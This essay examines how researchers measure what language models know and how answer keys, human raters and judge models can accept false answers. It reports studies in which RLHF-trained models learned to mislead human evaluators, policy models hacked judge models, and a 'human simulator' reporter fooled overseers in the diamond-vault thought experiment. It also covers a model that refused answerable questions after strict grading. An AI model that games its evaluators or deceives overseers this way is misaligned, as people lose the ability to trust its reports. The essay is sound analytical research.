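2. If the valid replies don't differ significantly from an even split, the status is again absent knowledge.
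3. Otherwise, they drop the least likely options until two remain.
4. If one of these two is significantly more frequent than the other, the model is consistent. If not, it is conflicted.

Measuring only a model's uncertainty would miss some of this. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is almost the same for probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% as for 60%, 20% and 20%, although only the second set has a clear favourite.

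The tests covered nine models, three sizes each of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. The questions came from four datasets: 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments, 1,000 questions from medical research, 3,596 Google searches, and 6,119 general questions that require combining several facts. For the last two datasets, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote two wrong options to go with each answer marked correct, so a model's choices depended partly on which wrong options GPT-4o wrote.

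Most models were consistently correct more often than in any other state. They were consistent more often than conflicted, and when they were conflicted, the answers they favored usually included the keyed one. Larger models in each family were consistently correct more often than smaller ones, and all the models did worse on medical questions than on general ones. When Xiao and colleagues added a passage containing evidence for the keyed answer, the share of consistently correct answers rose for every model and every dataset.

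Consistently wrong answers were harder to correct. Shortening the passage while keeping its content helped in every state except "consistent wrong". Naming the passage's source, such as a medical journal, and instructing the model to trust the passage over its own memory helped more. The two methods together raised the success rate by an average of 4.3% across all five states. Some of this improvement may come from the model following the instruction. Every passage also supported the answer key, so a model that replaced a true answer with a false one from the key would still be counted as moving from "consistent wrong" to "consistent correct".

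Xiao and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a question as the probabilities with which it gives each answer. Every model has such probabilities for every question, so even "absent knowledge" only means that they are roughly equal. Knowledge in this sense implies neither truth nor acceptance by evaluators. A model that consistently answers that Sydney is Australia's capital has "consistent wrong knowledge", even though the answer is false and evaluators would reject it. Newell's definition, on which knowledge is whatever predicts an agent's behaviour, comes closest to this usage.

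A simpler word for this state is "belief", and the paper itself calls it "a firmly held wrong belief". Replacing "knowledge" with "belief" in all five labels would change none of the results. The paper also uses the verb "know" in the ordinary way. It criticizes earlier research for not fully showing how well a model knows the answer to a question, and on any natural understanding a model that says "Sydney" 90 times out of 100 doesn't know the answer. Like the sociologists' usage, the paper's usage allows "knowledge" to be false but hardly allows anyone to "know" something false.

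The medical questions also make it less clear what "correct" means. In the medical research dataset, the keyed answer can be "yes", "no" or "maybe". A treatment either works or it doesn't, so "maybe" presumably describes the state of the evidence. If the keyed answer is "maybe", a model that consistently answers "yes" counts as having consistent wrong knowledge, even if a later trial shows that the treatment works.

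### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ask whether models know more than they say. They measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers, since it may lean towards a right answer without ever producing it. For a question q, let A be the set of correct answers and B the set of plausible incorrect ones. Let S(q, a) be a score that indicates how strongly the model favours answer a. Then

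K = (number of pairs (a, b) with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) ÷ (|A| × |B|),

where a comes from A, b comes from B, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of answers in the two sets. K is 1 if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and 0 if none does. A tie counts against the model. The full definition also averages K over all wordings of the question, but to save computing time they used only one wording.

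The researchers compare several ways of scoring answers. External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a small separate program that estimates whether an answer is correct from the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on other questions so that it couldn't memorise the answers. They say that the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher K on average than any external score, by more than chance would explain.

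The study used about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) each produced 1,000 answers to every question. K was higher with the internal score for every model and every kind of question, by an average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

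For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows such an answer perfectly, and compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison makes the claim less strange, since people know names that they can't recall. But in these cases the researchers had added the right answer, while the wrong ones all came from the model. It would be useful to know how the probe ranks a false answer that the model also never produced.

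Using the probe to choose among the model's own answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the answer from the answer key wherever it was missing from the model's answers, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

### From a database entry to a score

K is defined in terms of correct answers, but the procedure checks something else. One of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues print, about a bus called the Volvo B58, shows the difference.

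1. Wikidata's volunteers recorded Volvo Buses as the manufacturer of the Volvo B58.
2. The creators of a question set called EntityQuestions turned the entry into "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", with "Volvo Buses" as the answer.
3. Gemma-2-9B answered the question 1,000 times. It never produced "Volvo Buses", so the researchers added that answer to the list of candidates.
4. Another language model, the judge, compared each candidate with "Volvo Buses". It marked "Volvo" as correct, and "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" as incorrect.
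5. A program compared the scores of the two correct answers with those of the four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs.

After the first step, nobody checks who built the bus. A volunteer could easily have entered BMW by mistake, because BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The judge would then presumably have marked "BMW" and "BMW Group" as correct. The list wouldn't have included "Volvo Buses", because the model never produced it, so there would have been six pairs. The published scores for each answer are enough to work out what K would have been, and what would have happened if a stricter judge had rejected "Volvo" as too vague a name for Volvo Buses.

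| How the model's answers are scored | K as published | K if the judge had rejected "Volvo" | K if the key had said BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability of producing the answer** | 3/8 | 0/5 | 5/6 |
| **The same, adjusted for the answer's length** | 2/8 | 0/5 | 6/6 |
| **Probability of replying "True"** | 5/8 | 4/5 | 6/6 |
| **Probe** | 8/8 | 5/5 | 3/6 |

The model and the bus are the same in every column. With the right answer key, the model seems to have hidden knowledge that Volvo built the bus. With the wrong key, two of the external scores would show perfect knowledge that BMW built it, and the probe, which was right about Volvo, would look worst. One wrong answer in the key has little effect on an average over 1,700 questions, but it can reverse what the study implies about a particular fact.

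An entry can also be true and still produce a question with a false answer. Petroni and colleagues' key includes "Dani Alves plays with Barcelona", though the footballer had left the club three years before they published. The Wikidata relation behind the sentence covers a player's former clubs as well as his current one, so the mistake came from the template, which put the entry in the present tense.

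### Is the score about the world or about the key?

Such a score can be read as an estimate of how many facts the model gets right. The key is then fallible evidence of the truth, and each mistake in it makes the estimate worse. The score can also be read as a measure of agreement with the key itself. A K of 8/8 then means that the probe's ranking agrees perfectly with what Wikidata's volunteers wrote, as the judge understood it, even if the volunteers were wrong about the bus.

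A test score can be a claim about whether a model's answers are true, even though graders compare them only with an answer key. Similarly, a nurse looks only at the thermometer, but what she writes on the chart is about the patient, and she corrects it if she finds out that the thermometer reads two degrees high. The reliance on the key does give some appeal to the second interpretation, that the score measures only acceptance by evaluators.

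Researchers mostly treat their answer keys as fallible evidence of what is true. Gekhman and colleagues chose kinds of question that have a single, unambiguous answer, and discarded every question for which the judge failed to label any one of the candidate answers. They list wrong labels as a limitation of their stricter measure, which counts only questions with a K of 1, because one wrong label can change the result for a whole question. The labels record whether a candidate matches the key, which comes from Wikidata, so this limitation concerns the judge's errors and not Wikidata's. But the judge's errors are a limitation only if the researchers want to know more than which answers it accepts. Their conclusion that models store facts they don't express would also be much less interesting if "facts" meant only entries that volunteers had made in Wikidata.

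Comparisons between models are the best case for the second interpretation. A developer who wants to know whether this month's model does better than last month's may be content with a fixed answer key, mistakes included. The score under that key is final, like a ruling by Hart's scorer, but the key can still be wrong about who built the bus. A developer who announced that the new model knows more about buses could therefore be wrong, even if the model scored higher.

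The two interpretations have different consequences when an answer key contains mistakes, as researchers have found in several widely used tests. If the key was evidence of which answers are true, the old scores were wrong, and researchers should mark the answers again or at least allow for the error. If the scores measured only agreement with the key, they were accurate, and marking the answers against a corrected key measures something else.

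### Models as graders

Petroni and colleagues used a program that accepted only the exact word in the answer key. When BERT had to say what an English bulldog is a subclass of, the program rejected its first choice, "dogs", because the key had "dog". It also rejected "Labour" for the Australian party that spells its name "Labor". Gekhman and colleagues preferred a language model as their judge because it can mark such answers correct.

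The judge is a separate evaluator from the people who wrote the answer key. Wikidata's volunteers accepted that Volvo Buses made the B58. The judge accepted only that "Volvo" was a close enough match for "Volvo Buses", which doesn't depend on who made the bus. A defender of the acceptance reading has to say which evaluator she means, because the two can disagree. If the judge had rejected "Volvo", the volunteers might well have accepted it. The truth-entailing reading doesn't require this choice, because it treats both as ways of finding out whether an answer is true, which can fail for different reasons.

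Gekhman and colleagues also had people check the judge's labels, so humans made the final decision on whether it had matched the answers properly. A judge without an answer key has a harder task, because it must decide for itself who built the bus. If its developers trained it on much the same text as the model it is grading, the two may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the answer was true. On the acceptance reading, that agreement would still be enough for the model to count as knowing the answer.

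### Do language models treat "know" as implying truth?

A judge that only compares answers with a key doesn't need to understand the word "know". But if a developer asked a judge whether another model knows that p, the verdict would depend on how the judge interprets "know".

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested fifteen models on the difference between knowledge, belief and fact. When asked to check a true statement p, the models were right 85.7% of the time if the question was direct and 92.1% if the speaker first said "I know that p". The models may have improved because they grasp factivity, meaning that p follows if the speaker really knows that p, or because they simply defer to confident speakers. False statements should separate these explanations, because a model that only trusts confident speakers would accept them too. However, Suzgun and colleagues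 set no correct answer for false claims to know, and it isn't obvious what the answer should be. If a user says "I know that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Is it?", the true answer is "no", even though "yes" follows from what she has said.

A larger version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. It covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and concluded that most of the models lack a robust understanding that knowledge requires truth. It also tested whether models recognize what a user believes. If a user says that she believes something and asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes, even if the belief is false. GPT-4o answered such questions correctly 98.2% of the time for true beliefs and 64.4% for false ones. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Ignorance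 of the facts probably doesn't explain these drops. The newest models in the study were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*.

The models seem to have treated "believe" as though it implied truth. They tended not to confirm that the user believed something false, perhaps because they were answering a question about the fact itself. The same habit would produce the right answer with "know". A model that rejects every falsehood will deny that anyone knows that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and will seem to understand that "know" implies truth, even if it would also deny that anyone believes that Sydney is the capital.

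A developer who wants a judge model that applies "know" correctly has to test it on both "know" and "believe". If the model is told that a man is sure Sydney is the capital of Australia, the correct answer is that he believes it but doesn't know it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are old by now, and newer models may do better.

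## Experiments in which evaluators accept false answers

A test with an answer key can also show how often evaluators misjudge answers. The usual measure is the false-acceptance rate, the share of false answers that an evaluator group accepts. Several teams have measured how this rate changes when developers train a model to win its evaluators' approval. A thought experiment from 2021 illustrates why it might rise.

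### The diamond and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the start of a camera's footage and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge from the predicted footage whether the diamond will be safe, and the system carries out plans that look good to them. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others might let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

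Christiano and colleagues say that in the second case the predictor "knows" about the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the footage correctly. They want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using what the predictor has computed. Training might produce either of two reporters. The direct translator reports in human terms what the predictor has represented as true. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the footage, and answers with that.

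| | Clumsy tampering that people notice | Skilled tampering that people miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the diamond in the room?** | No | No |
| **Direct translator's answer** | No | No |
| **Human simulator's answer** | No | Yes |
| **Answer that people accept** | No | Yes |

Developers can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer reliably, such as those in the first column. On these questions, people's beliefs are true and match what the predictor represents, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour either. If people made an occasional mistake, training would favour the human simulator, which would copy the mistake. Without such mistakes, the reporters give different answers only when the system carries out a plan that people can't follow, which is when the owner of the diamond most needs an honest answer.

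On the acceptance reading, the human simulator does nothing wrong in the second column. The people watching accept "yes", so the system knows that the diamond is in the room. If the direct translator says "no", they reject its answer, so it doesn't know that the diamond is gone. A defender of this reading can still say that the simulator's answer is false, because she has redefined "know" but not "true". But she can't say that the simulator claims to know something it doesn't, so to explain what is wrong with it she needs another term that implies truth.

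The direct translator can also be wrong, because it reports what the predictor has represented, and Christiano and colleagues allow that a clever human might fool the predictor too. The translator would then report that the diamond was in the room when it wasn't, so on the truth-entailing reading it wouldn't know this. But in the case that worries them, the predictor is right and only the people are mistaken.

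### People judging answers before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes people accept more false answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training with a reward model that Arai and Tsugawa discuss. Wen and Zhong's team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs written by a second model.

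The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and had the evaluators judge the model's outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. They counted an output as accepted if the evaluator's confidence in it was above 50%.

For the passages, the researchers tried two rewards. One was based on people's verdicts on answers of the same kind, and the other on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests.

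| Task and reward | Share of outputs accepted | Evaluators' error rate | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passages, verdicts on similar answers** | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| **Passages, general preferences** | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| **Programs, two simple tests** | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely rose in any of the three. If it had not changed, the changes in acceptance and error would mean that roughly 11, 8 and 14 more outputs per hundred were both false and accepted. On the passages, where evaluators chose between two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

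Wen and colleagues checked other explanations for the rise in false acceptances. They calculated the false-acceptance rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it didn't rise just because the model was failing on different questions. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model's training, so a few individuals weren't responsible. Reduced effort didn't explain the rise either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. The rise therefore seems to have come from what they originally rewarded.

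After training, evaluators accepted between 6 and 14 more outputs in every hundred, so the models knew more on the acceptance reading. They knew hardly anything more on the truth-entailing reading, and people had become worse at telling what the models knew in that sense.

One possible way around a model's evaluators is to read its internal states, as the direct translator does in the thought experiment. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a probe detected those programs almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried the probe on their own model, it did little better than guessing. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did much better on factual questions, but it was trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect, and people can't supply those labels in the vault.

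These results are old and concern small models. The evaluators were also rushed and had no help, so a defender of human judgement could reasonably ask for a fairer test.

### Giving the evaluators help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave evaluators more support. In their first study, 192 people talked with a 2023 version of GPT-4 about questions that were hard for non-specialists. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

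In the second study, participants read long answers from the same model and then researched them online. One group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Earlier results were more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested sandwiching, in which less expert people use a model to try to match a more expert group. People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy works as long as people can answer some questions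 that the model gets wrong, but it requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes, and it will help less as models improve.

### Language models as evaluators

Developers increasingly use language models as judges where they have no answer key, and researchers can run many more experiments with model judges than with human ones. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge model rated their solutions correct. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table gives the results for the smaller of the two, which has half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

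| Size of the judge | Accuracy on new problems | Answers to new problems that the judge accepted | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5 billion parameters** | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 44.9% → 99% |
| **3 billion** | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 26.5% → 86% |
| **7 billion** | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16.1% → 47% |

With the middle judge, the acceptance reading implies that the model went from knowing the answers to 57% of the problems to knowing 91%. Over the same period, the share it answered correctly fell from a third to a quarter.

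Larger judges accepted fewer false answers than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size differed between families. Wang measures each rise in the false-acceptance rate as a share of the largest rise possible, so a judge whose rate goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it rose 40 points out of a possible 80. Judges of seven or eight billion parameters from three families scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same small model.

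As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points of accuracy, while no pairing of model and judge had gained more than about 4 points on average. The smaller model showed no clear gain and stayed close to 33%. The judge may therefore not be the reason that model's accuracy stayed flat in some cases, but it is the most likely cause of the fall to 9%, since no such fall occurred in the control. Wang's study is a single-author preprint. He discloses that Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, did all the computing and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and that he checked the results.

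*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) shows that an obvious remedy, a stricter grader, can have drawbacks. In 814 training runs, models of seven or eight billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

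After training with a lenient judge, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per hundred new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key. Models mostly repeated a false answer only on the question for which it was rewarded, and gave few similar false answers to new questions.

Yue and Vance then tightened the same judge until it accepted only 35% of the answers that the untrained model gave. The judge now rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers in the training set about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct, but now accepted only answers above 0.98. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former capitals that it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those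 it had refused.

Making the judge stricter reduced its acceptance of false answers but made it reject more true ones. If knowledge means acceptance by this judge, the model doesn't know any capital that the judge would reject, although it can still name nearly all of them. A majority vote of five equally strict judges still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers, because the judges tended to reject the same ones.

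More encouragingly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that training models to argue against each other in front of a judge can keep the judge robust throughout training. (RLAIF is training on the approval of an AI model, and reward hacking means earning that approval without doing the task better.) Debate should make mistakes easier for the judge to spot. But adding a critic doesn't guarantee a robust judge. The paper also describes a similar experiment in which the model that gave the answers became more accurate, but the model that criticised them learned to exploit the judge.

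### Being persuaded

Studies of persuasion usually measure changes in opinion or behaviour rather than whether people accept false answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated their agreement again. The AI systems moved people's ratings 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, and an AI system raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

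None of these results is a false-acceptance rate. There is no answer key for whether someone should support a policy or give 40 pence to charity, and people can also be persuaded of something true, as when a doctor convinces a patient that antibiotics won't cure his cold.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share that were inaccurate and how much listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. These results suggest that listeners couldn't tell which claims were false, but researchers would have to ask about each claim separately to find out how many false ones listeners accepted.

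The changes of mind didn't last well either. Among people who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If acceptance of factual answers fades in the same way, and a model knows only what evaluators accept, then it would know less over time.

### Who decides which answers are false?

To count the false answers that a group accepts, researchers need a standard of truth from outside the group. For the passages, Wen and colleagues relied on the answers of three to five people who had worked on the same questions without a time limit. For the programs, they used an average of 34 tests per problem, which people had also written without a time limit. Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if it matched the answer key or a stronger model accepted it, and human annotators agreed with that model on 93% of the items they checked.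 Wang used a program that compared the final number in each solution with the recorded answer. A check of 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the program had marked wrong found that the program had misread 5.7% of them.

A defender of the acceptance reading can reply that these standards are only the verdicts of better-informed groups. Hurried readers accepted an answer that unhurried readers rejected. Without mentioning truth, she can say that the model knows the answer relative to the hurried readers but not relative to the unhurried ones, and that we should usually prefer the unhurried group. This fairly describes the procedure for the passages, since the standard there was a vote.

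But she needs a reason to call the second group better informed rather than just different. The natural one is that people with more time to read a passage are more likely to find out what it says. That assumes the passage says something whether or not anyone has noticed it. Without this assumption, she would have no more reason to judge the hurried readers' verdicts by the unhurried readers' than the other way round.

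Her reply is even harder to defend in arithmetic. In one of Wang's examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A more careful group would say 41, but the judge was wrong about the sum, not about what such a group would say.

In Christiano and colleagues' thought experiment, better-informed evaluators can still accept false answers. They consider having the vault's operator answer the training questions, since he knows about tampering that an observer would miss. A reporter could then learn to give the answers that the best-informed human would believe. They also consider giving people AI assistants that help them discover new facts about the world, but a reporter could learn to give the answers that people with those assistants would believe. Each improvement catches more thefts, but if the system's plan depends on something that even the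 improved group doesn't understand, the group will accept that the diamond is in the room, and a reporter that imitates the group will give the same answer.

The defender might finally appeal to an ideal group that never makes a mistake. It would accept no false answers, but only because she had defined it as always right. She could instead describe a group that had investigated until further investigation would be useless. Nobody can consult such a group today, and it could still be wrong about the diamond if the thief had destroyed all the evidence.

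## Wrong answer keys and results awaiting review

Fallible experts, not an ideal group, write the answer keys for the tests that companies use to compare their models, and other people sometimes check the keys later. Between July 2025 and July 2026, auditors found many wrong or unusable items in three widely used tests. Their descriptions of these faults show whether they thought they were correcting mistakes or only adopting a new standard.

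### A mathematics test with errors in 42% of its problems

FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it, with funding from OpenAI. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and an automatic grader marks the answer right or wrong.

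In May 2026 Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them before it changed any scores. The 12 June changelog entry in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and another 12 as removed, 42% in total. The errors were "small but critical", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and every model scored higher on the new version, though the ranking stayed much the same.

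Higher scores suggest that the old version often marked right answers wrong. Some of the rise may instead come from clarifying confusing questions or removing unanswerable ones.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair that separates these causes. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of the hardest problems. In one, the grader was at fault, so Epoch marked the old answers again and found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. In the other, the question itself was wrong. The old answers were to a different question, so Epoch gave the corrected one to every model that had scored above 10%. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

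Suppose that the five models scored by the faulty grader met every other condition for knowledge. On the truth-entailing reading, they knew the answer when they gave it, despite the grader's error. On the acceptance reading, with the grader as evaluator, they came to know it on 23 January, when Epoch repaired the grader, although they had done no further work.

Epoch's own wording fits the truth-entailing reading. Epoch also found a misprint in a problem it had published as an illustration, and wrote that several models "had in fact been getting the right answer to the mis-stated problem". So it called the answers right while its grader was still rejecting them. It left those scores unchanged because the problem was only an illustration, so the official scores still count the answers as wrong.

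### Errors or expert disagreement?

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. The organisers took only questions that leading models had failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, says reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. Both rules made wrong answer keys more likely. Under the first, a model that gave the true answer to a question with a wrong key counted as having failed, which helped the question meet the organisers' requirement.

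FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the research literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025. It used one of these agents together with independent experts to check 321 questions without images (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research contradicted about 30% of the keyed answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

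*About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), an online post that quotes the audit at length, includes some of the bad questions. One asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the keyed answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it would probably be a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it as part of the Earth's matter. Another asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The keyed answer is one hour, with a citation to the official American standard for medicines. FutureHouse read the same standard and found that the one-hour limit applied only to vials and that ampoules were for immediate use. A contributor can misread a standard even though people wrote it, just as Hart's scorer can misapply the scoring rule.

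The organisers ran their own checks and revised their paper. They report an "expert disagreement rate", not an error rate, of 15.4% for all the public questions and about 18% for those on biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the second figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The online post, updated after this reply, describes the 18% as an error rate. But experts can disagree about a correct key or agree on a wrong one, so the two rates aren't the same.

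The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam came closer to the language of the acceptance reading than any other body that responded to these audits. But they used several reviewers because one would sometimes know of a crucial paper, perhaps decades old, that the others had missed. Such a paper can show whether a key is right, but it would be an indirect way to find out whether the reviewers agree. The organisers had also offered rewards for reports of wrong keys, which they call "label error". They add that some questions come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily verify. The key to such a question might be true even though no outside expert yet has good reason to accept it.

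Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions for the technology company Alibaba. They confirmed 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, each with a note of the expertise that someone would need to settle it. They call their repairs "corrective rather than creative", because a repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. On the questions whose wording or key they had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. On the whole test it rose from 33% to 43%. (Both comparisons leave out questions with images.)

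Some of these questions also had new wording, so the jump from 14% to 52% doesn't mean that the old key rejected a true answer on 38 in every hundred. Zhai and colleagues looked for suspicious keys by having leading models attempt each question up to eight times and comparing their answers with the key. Experts made the final decisions, but giving the most scrutiny to keys that models disagree with will tend to uncover the errors that had lowered models' scores. An error in the key would be easier to miss if the models gave the same wrong answer.

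One of their repairs is also debatable. Speculative decoding is a way of making a language model faster, in which a draft model proposes each next word and the target model accepts or rejects it. The probability of acceptance is

r = min(1, P_target(t) ÷ P_draft(t)),

where P_target(t) and P_draft(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to the proposed word t. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The key said less than 1, because graphics chips calculate the two sets of probabilities slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. They are right about the algorithm, but the contributor may have been right about the chips, in which case the old and new keys answer different questions.

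Suppose the question was about the algorithm, and a model answered "exactly 1" in 2025. On the truth-entailing reading, the model may well have known the answer, and the organisers' key was mistaken. On the acceptance reading, it knew the answer relative to Zhai's team but not to the organisers, and the two groups would not contradict each other. But Zhai and colleagues plainly mean to contradict the old key, which they label "incorrect".

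### When software tests decide

In programming, the evaluator is often a suite of tests that runs the model's code. Each task in SWE-bench Pro comes from the history of a real software project. The model has to add a feature, and its code must pass new tests for that feature without breaking anything else. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), after finding faults in the benchmark it had used before, but by July it had changed its mind about SWE-bench Pro.

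OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. Leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Neither review covered the tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true figure could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a one-person audit of the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, though that wouldn't include tasks that were too easy to pass.

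The claim at issue is that the model knows its code adds the feature. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular name for part of the program, so they rejected working code. On the acceptance reading, with the tests as evaluator, the model didn't know that this code worked, even if it had run the code and seen it work. Other tests checked too little and accepted incomplete code. On the same reading, the model knew that this code added the feature, although a user who tried the feature would find part of it missing. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

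The acceptance reading is more plausible for software than for chemistry. The people who run a software project decide what a new feature should do, and if they want a certain name, code that uses another name isn't finished. To that extent, their acceptance settles what counts as correct. OpenAI's complaint was that the models couldn't find out what these people wanted. But once the project's owners have said what they want, whether the code does it doesn't depend on their acceptance.

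The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had copied solutions from the records of past changes to the projects. A copied solution may work, and the model may know that it works, as someone who looks up a fact knows it. But the model hasn't shown that it knows how to write the solution, which is what the test was meant to measure.

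### Corrections or new standards

| Test | What the auditors found | How they or the organisers described it |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath** | 147 of 350 problems needed correcting or removing | Epoch AI: errors, which a new version of the test corrects |
| **Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology** | FutureHouse: research contradicted 29% of keys. The organisers, who also included health: 18% | FutureHouse: keys in conflict with published evidence. The organisers: disagreement among experts |
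| **Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects** | 1,143 questions repaired and 689 uncertain, out of 2,500 | Zhai and colleagues: corrections that preserve what each question tests |
| **SWE-bench Pro** | 200 or 249 of 731 tasks broken | OpenAI: broken tasks, and a recommendation retracted |

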